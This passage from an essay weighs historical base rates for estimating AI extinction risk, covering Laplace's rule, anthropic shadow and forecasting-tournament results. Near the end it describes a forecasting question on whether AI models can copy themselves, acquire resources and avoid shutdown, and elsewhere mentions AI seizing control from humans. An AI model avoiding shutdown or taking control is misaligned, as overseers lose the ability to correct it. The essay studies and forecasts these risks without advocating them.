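Cowen is probably right that anyone redoing world history would keep the printing press, and that fire was worth the risk on balance. But the people making these judgements today enjoy the benefits and did not die in the seventeenth century's wars. Even a change that killed a third of humanity might look worthwhile to the survivors' descendants several centuries later.

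### Why recent history may be the better guide

Recent history has much better records than prehistory. Two estimates of the rise in British output per worker between 1780 and 1840 are fairly close, at 38% and 46%, whereas estimates of the Neanderthal population differ by a factor of 14. AI companies also have to deal with courts, insurers and safety inspectors, none of which existed in the Stone Age.

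A longer record helps only if the extra years resemble the case in question. The centuries before cars existed, for example, are no help in estimating how often cars crash. Similarly, more than 299,000 years without complex machines provide very little evidence about how people manage them.

The most important argument for relying on recent history is that the effects of AI, like those of earlier technologies, will be caused by the people who control it. Andreessen describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, are much less optimistic, but they also start from the history of technology, which suggests to them that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. On that view, the right precedents are the companies that sold leaded petrol and the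 governments that used machine guns to build empires, rather than the Neanderthals.

This argument is sound if AI stays under someone's control, but whether it will is the main question in dispute. Earlier technologies had no goals of their own, so their record can't settle it.

Recent history is also less reassuring than its defenders sometimes imply. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that in the last century science and technology have made possible nuclear bombs and the means to coordinate their use on a wide scale. An average over 250 years hides this increase in danger, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about a third of that time. The paper also gives reasons to think extinction would be difficult to bring about. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, and the few who remained would have to be unable to sustain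 themselves or have children. These reasons are less reassuring about a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty behind this dispute the reference class problem. If 40% of new restaurants in a town have failed but 80% of those on one street have, someone opening a restaurant on that street must decide which figure to use to estimate the risk. A narrower class usually fits a case better, but it may contain too few examples to give a reliable figure.

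Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the choice of reference class is a problem for most theories of probability, including those that treat probability as degree of belief. Part of his answer was that a probability is always relative to some condition, so "40% in the town" and "80% on this street" can both be correct. He conceded that this does not settle which figure to act on.

Statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions. An insurer with a million customers can try different ways of grouping them and see which groupings predict deaths best. But *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) finds that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case. The arrival of superintelligence would be such a case, and nobody has a set of similar arrivals on which to test the groupings.

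Alexander illustrates this with two base rates. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one, and the older one always disappeared, so the rate is about 100%. One could object that the first list counts the plough equally with the hydrogen bomb, and that the second counts as victims some species that may simply have evolved into their successors. Alexander offers the lists as an example of what readers of the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis", in which each side can keep answering the other with a new class until someone gives a reason to prefer one class to another.

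People often call such estimates the "outside view". The term originally meant setting aside the details of a case and looking at how often similar cases, known as a reference class, had turned out a certain way. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias by guesswork, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction, among other things. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class.

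Kokotajlo's main concern is that these other methods gain undeserved credibility from their association with reference classes. Forecasters have evidence that reference classes improve predictions, but that is no evidence for trusting a feeling that something is too strange to happen. He still likes reference classes and thinks each of the other methods is useful in some situations, even the suspicion of strange ideas, but he wants people to name the method they are using so that others can ask which class they chose and why.

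He distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rely on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, most of the precedents in this debate are analogies. Neanderthals, steam engines and Spanish soldiers differ greatly from one another, and AI may differ even more from all of them. Calling these precedents a reference class wrongly suggests that they are a sample.

### One rule, four answers

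The same formula can give very different results for different reference classes. Laplace's rule of succession also has a version for periods of time. If n years have passed without an event, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

The rule starts from the assumption that every yearly risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Then the chance of n safe years in a row is 1 / (n + 1), and the chance of n + m safe years is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years will also be safe, (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

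Human extinction did not happen in the 250 years of recent history or in the 300,000 years of long-run history. For the next 75 years, these records give

75 / (250 + 75 + 1) = 23%

75 / (300,000 + 75 + 1) = 0.025%

The other two rows of the table use the original version of the rule, because they count events instead of years.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
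| Years since the Industrial Revolution began | 250 without human extinction | 23% chance of extinction in the next 75 years |
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 without human extinction | 0.025% chance of extinction in the next 75 years |
| Economic revolutions (farming and industry) | 2 survived out of 2 | 25% chance that the next one ends in extinction |
| Hominins that modern humans met or could have met | 4 lost out of 4 | 83% chance that the next such species is lost |

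None of these figures is an estimate of the risk from AI. The first two cover extinction from any cause, over a period when superintelligence did not exist. The 25% comes from two cases, neither of which came close to ending humanity. The 83% is based on Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*, although only the first two are known to have met modern humans. With those two alone, the rule gives 75%.

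The first two rows are a problem for sceptics who prefer recent history because it seems safe, since narrowing the record to that period raises the estimate about 900-fold. The estimate rises because the years left out were safe too, and a short safe record rules out very little. If the risk of extinction were one in a thousand every year, humanity would have a 78% chance of surviving 250 years, so recent history is quite compatible with a risk of that size. Surviving 300,000 years at that risk would be practically impossible. The same yearly risk would mean a 7% chance of extinction in the next 75 years.

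The record for superintelligence is even shorter, at zero years. The formula then gives 75 / 76, or 99%, for the next 75 years, but it gives 1 in 2 if one treats those 75 years as a single trial. Without any data, the rule just returns its starting assumption, and the result depends on the unit of time. Someone who assumed from the start that high yearly risks were implausible would get a much lower figure with the same lack of data.

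### The limit on natural extinction risk

The long record is very useful for dangers that have existed all along. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, including any causes that nobody has yet discovered. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

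e^(−μt)

A species with a 1 in 14,000 risk of extinction each year would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of the age of *Homo sapiens*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider a higher annual risk almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is one in ten, so they have only modest confidence that the true risk is lower.

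| Record of survival | Yearly risk is probably below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, cautious date) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The lowest risk estimates come from the survival of a whole genus, most of whose species have died out, so they are less informative about any single species. But other evidence also suggests that natural risks are low. A typical hominin species lasted about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, but people survived the most severe one of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

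Even at the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction in the next 75 years is less than 0.1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that this limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. It can't be used for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which earlier humans never faced.

They use the Cuban missile crisis to show how much larger the new risks could be. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and one in two. If just one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, Kennedy's lower figure gives a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year, more than four times the highest natural rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider possible. Kennedy's odds and the one in a thousand are both guesses, but the calculation shows how quickly a new danger can exceed all the old ones.

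The Neanderthals show how badly a long record of survival can mislead when something new arrives. By 45,000 years ago they had existed for about 385,000 years. Laplace's rule would have given them a 1.5% chance of dying out in the next 6,000 years, but they were almost certainly extinct by the end of that period. The estimate was reasonable for the dangers they had faced before, but it did not account for modern humans, who had just reached Europe.

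### Does survival hide past dangers?

All these calculations use humanity's survival as evidence that the dangers were small. The selection effect that weakens the evidence from failed doomsday predictions also applies to this evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk of rare disasters.

"Anthropic Shadow" gives the example of an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humans only a 10% chance of survival. Among 2,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 1,000, and people would survive on 100 of those, as well as on the 1,000 planets that had no eruption. Of the 1,100 planets that still have people, only 100, or 9%, would have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times as high as the rate in the survivors' histories.

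The gap is larger for deadlier events. No surviving planet has a record of a disaster that nobody could survive, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Max Tegmark and Bostrom had given a similar warning in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) about events that could destroy the Earth or even the observable universe. They argued that nearly four billion years of life on Earth are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

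Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect undermines their limits. They supposed that humans needed some time to become capable of studying their past. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, the few species that reached this stage would have got there unusually fast and look back on a short history. Humans look back on at least 200,000 years, which is hard to explain unless the risk was low. In the simplest version of their model, correcting for the effect never doubled the limits. The limits failed only when reaching this stage early was practically impossible, which they considered implausible.

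Others deny that any correction is needed. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) replaces extinction with a harmless outcome, in which each eruption has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky have had fewer eruptions, on average, than people with a green one. But once they have counted their eruptions, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about how often eruptions happen.

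The essay then addresses whether it matters that people can observe only their own survival. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random, and lives. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If survival were no evidence about which gun was chosen, the player would have no reason to keep it for a second round. But players who always keep it have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who always switch have about a 0.1% chance, since they must use the dangerous gun once. Survival is therefore very good evidence about the gun, even though a dead player could not have observed the result.

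*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) explains why the figure of 5.5 is wrong. Survivors tend to have experienced fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

To check this with the volcano example, suppose that people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. If the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period, the probability of exactly one eruption is 39%. If the chance is 1 in 2, the probability is only 0.5%. Multiplying both figures by the 10% chance of surviving one eruption doesn't change their ratio, so the record is still about 72 times more likely under the lower rate. Survivors can therefore use the observed frequency without adjusting it.

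Thomas adds that a Martian who watched Earth from a safe distance would have the same evidence about its volcanoes as a human, and should reach the same estimate. He thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their limits, because their original calculation already used the evidence properly.

According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the anthropic shadow still arises if there are a great many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. But there is no obvious reason to choose that comparison group, and "the same point" is hard to define for an alien species, so I think Thomas has the better argument.

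If he is right, the failure of every past prediction of human extinction is somewhat more reassuring than the selection effect alone suggests. Humanity's survival is evidence that the risks it has already faced were not extremely high. This holds for nuclear war, although eight decades are a short record, but not for superintelligence, which humanity has not yet faced.

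## How forecasters have used history to judge AI risk

Anyone who puts a number on the risk from AI has to decide which past events to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has collected such numbers and the reasons behind them since 2022. Its participants include specialists in AI or other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions.

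### The 2022 tournament and its accuracy

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants discussed one another's forecasts and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these median forecasts:

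| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Year an AI first wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 |

Neither group persuaded the other much. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, earlier than either group had forecast. Later that year the institute reported on the accuracy of the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but neither group was clearly more accurate across all subjects.

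The experts were therefore less wrong about AI progress, which counts a little against forecasting AI from the usual pace of change. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, since a forecaster can misjudge when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters' mistake would matter more if they had thought humanity was safe mainly because they expected AI to arrive late. Some argued that 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI. But in the institute's next study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in over 95% of economically relevant fields.

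Nobody has demonstrated skill at forecasting events as distant as 2100. Most research on forecasting covers questions that resolve within two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work made superforecasters widely known, and his colleagues found that experts could beat a simple extrapolation of base rates on some questions even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years.

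### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Scott Alexander later suggested that the gap might have arisen because many participants in the tournament had hardly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute began looking for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The results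 therefore show how two selected groups disagreed, not how opinion divides among experts in general.

Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

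| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the least worried member of the concerned group was still slightly more worried than the most worried sceptic. The medians moved a little, but mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

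When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group, so the gap does not come mainly from the strict definition.

### Slow change or the arrival of a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to beliefs that go well beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group focused on what happened to other species when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

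The precedents raised during the project included the Industrial Revolution, the extinctions that followed the spread of *Homo sapiens*, earlier fears about technology, and the economic growth from past inventions. A sceptic called Blake in the study cited forecasts of mass famine, the scare over Halley's comet and the Year 2000 bug. Blake also cited the fear of nuclear war, but admitted that "the jury's still out" on that one. Blake thought such theories fail because the world has more variables than anyone can track.

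Wesley, a concerned participant, accepted that the future would be surprising but asked why nearly all the surprises should be good for humans. He compared AI progress to a car with a stuck accelerator and no working brakes. Because the driver has not crashed yet, a forecaster who relies on the record would predict more safe driving, even though the car keeps speeding up. Blake replied that a crash would be no surprise, but that the concerned group was predicting one between mile 1 and mile 1.1. A single century is a similarly short stretch of the species' long history.

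Blake's reply works against anyone who picks this century for no particular reason. The concerned group picked it because AI more capable than humans might arrive by its end, and most sceptics expected that too. But Wesley's car analogy assumes part of the conclusion, because a car with a stuck accelerator is already out of control.

The two sides also disagreed about what past growth implies. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out that many technologies have helped to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Books spread the knowledge needed to print more books, trucks deliver parts for trucks, and engineers use computer chips to design better chips. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that the supply of inventive people had always limited this feedback and that AI would remove the limit, an argument similar to Kremer's theory of population and ideas.

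Their forecasts differed accordingly. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The sceptics' median was 2%, and their highest forecast was below the concerned group's lowest. Participants from both groups also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no difference. Vincent argued that economically useful AI and dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Stella thought that if people had used AI to produce that much growth, they must have found a way to control it. So even if the participants had agreed about whether AI would repeat the great accelerations of the past, they would still have disagreed about risk.

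### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

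The maxim can't settle the dispute, because a claim looks extraordinary only against some reference class, and the two groups had chosen different ones.

Teshi, a concerned participant, described a similar split in how people multiplied probabilities. Sceptics multiplied the chances of all the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants did the same for the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If either list has five independent items, each with an even chance, the product is about 3%, so the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second about 97%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but each side still has to explain why its default outcome would happen if nobody did anything special.

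Two participants changed their forecasts after thinking about history. One member of the concerned group went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that the extinctions caused by humans were "substantially less bleak" than expected. Rosenberg and colleagues say in one place that this evidence concerned other species of *Homo* and in another that it concerned nonhuman species, and the extinction rates for the two groups differ greatly. The revision cut this person's estimate by nearly a quarter, but it was still about 146 times the median sceptic's final forecast.

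A sceptic moved the other way, from 0.4% to 1.1%. The sceptic worried partly about a period when AIs would be gaining control over humans without yet being clearly superior, and compared it to the Thucydides trap. The trap, named after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. The comparison has more to do with bargaining problems between humans and AIs than with the extinction of mammoths.

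### The next thousand years

The groups disagreed much less when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of more than half the human population, and very low well-being. Well-being counted as very low if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The rating was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| When at least one of these harms occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
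|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Based on the last row, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of serious harm over the whole period, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the centuries.

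The resemblance is partly misleading, because the two groups feared different things. In the sceptics' separate forecasts for this century, very low well-being accounts for 6.5 of the 7.6 percentage points. They gave 1% to the loss of more than half the population, and only a few hundredths of a percent to each route to extinction. The concerned group gave 12% to AI causing extinction intentionally. Very low well-being would not be an AI catastrophe, in the sense of mass death or permanent loss of control, if people still ran their own affairs.

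The two groups still disagreed about timing. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars, and thought robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, against 4% in the concerned group. These arguments from slow diffusion may explain why so many sceptics who put the risk this century close to zero still regarded AI as a serious long-term danger.

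### A test due by 2030

The participants also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer together. The best they found was whether an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, now called METR, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can do all of the following:

- make workable plans to copy themselves without human help
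- acquire the resources they need
- avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment

The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe about tenfold, to 1%, while a negative one would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%.

Even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point. A positive answer would widen that pair's gap from about 23 points to 30, because the concerned member would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more. A negative answer would narrow it to about 19.

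Part of the reason is arithmetic. If C is some future finding, a consistent forecaster's present estimate of the risk must equal

P(C) × risk if C happens + P(not C) × risk if it doesn't

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to any finding that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. One sceptic recognised this during the project. After guessing that they had an even chance of changing their mind within seven years, almost certainly towards a higher estimate, they immediately raised their forecast tenfold.

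The question about self-copying AI stays open until the end of 2030. Since 2023, AI agents have become much better at the separate skills involved, such as hacking and working for long periods without help, so a positive answer is more plausible than most of the sceptics thought. That answer still requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them.

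Another of the 2030 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by then. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. On any ordinary reading AI has already done so, as with Erdős's conjecture about distances. But the median sceptic had expected such a success to make no real difference to the risk, and the median concerned participant had expected it to make very little.

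Each group expected to learn most from people like itself. For the sceptics, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the second question would not have changed their forecasts. Relying on like-minded people may be reasonable if they would change their minds only for good reasons, but it leaves little evidence that would move both groups.

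The answers were also unstable. The institute asked the concerned group how worried they would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much deadlier than the first. Participants who spent about ten minutes on the question gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe in that case. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, below their original forecast. Because the groups were small and not everyone answered every question, these figures are better evidence of how participants reasoned than of how much the evidence should change anyone's forecast.

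### Arguments from the past on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in public debate, without bringing opponents together. It used several language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* and sort each premise into one of five types: a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about causes, or a value.

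The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When the models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The share was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. On existential risk, speakers mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts or values.

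The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that throughout history people have found countermeasures to new technologies, so that each breakthrough begins a cat-and-mouse game. He expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as spam filters block unwanted email. In reply, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in effect appealed to the history of software. He compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done with complex software.

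LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared in separate episodes, and both regarded extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's pattern depends on people surviving the first attack long enough to build a defence. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance, in which case a record of successful repairs would offer little reassurance. LeCun's pattern therefore applies only if early AI failures are small enough to learn from, which was also at issue in the debate over AI as normal technology.

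Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. This gives only weak support to the sceptics' complaint that fears about AI depend on unusually long chains of reasoning. For about three-quarters of the conclusions across all topics, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The speakers were all guests on one technology-minded podcast, however, and may not argue as other people do.

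### The 2026 expert panel

The most recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It gives forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

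| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are the experts' medians. They use the tournament's threshold, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so the 10% can be compared with the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The two are close, but the panel contains different people and each of its figures assumes a particular pace of progress. The figures shouldn't be compared with those from the 2023 study, whose participants had in mind an existential catastrophe, which would be far worse.

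The pace of AI progress makes a fivefold difference to the forecast risk by 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. AI already seems to have outpaced the slow scenario in mathematics, but the rapid scenario would require much more, including physical skill equal to that of the best humans.

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share among experts was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Some respondents thought AI would be involved in almost every route to disaster, including war and disease, while others expected war and disease to remain largely separate from AI.

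Panellists also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. There may be some evidence on this well before 2100. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that such an event, if it occurred, had a 50% chance of coming by 2035.
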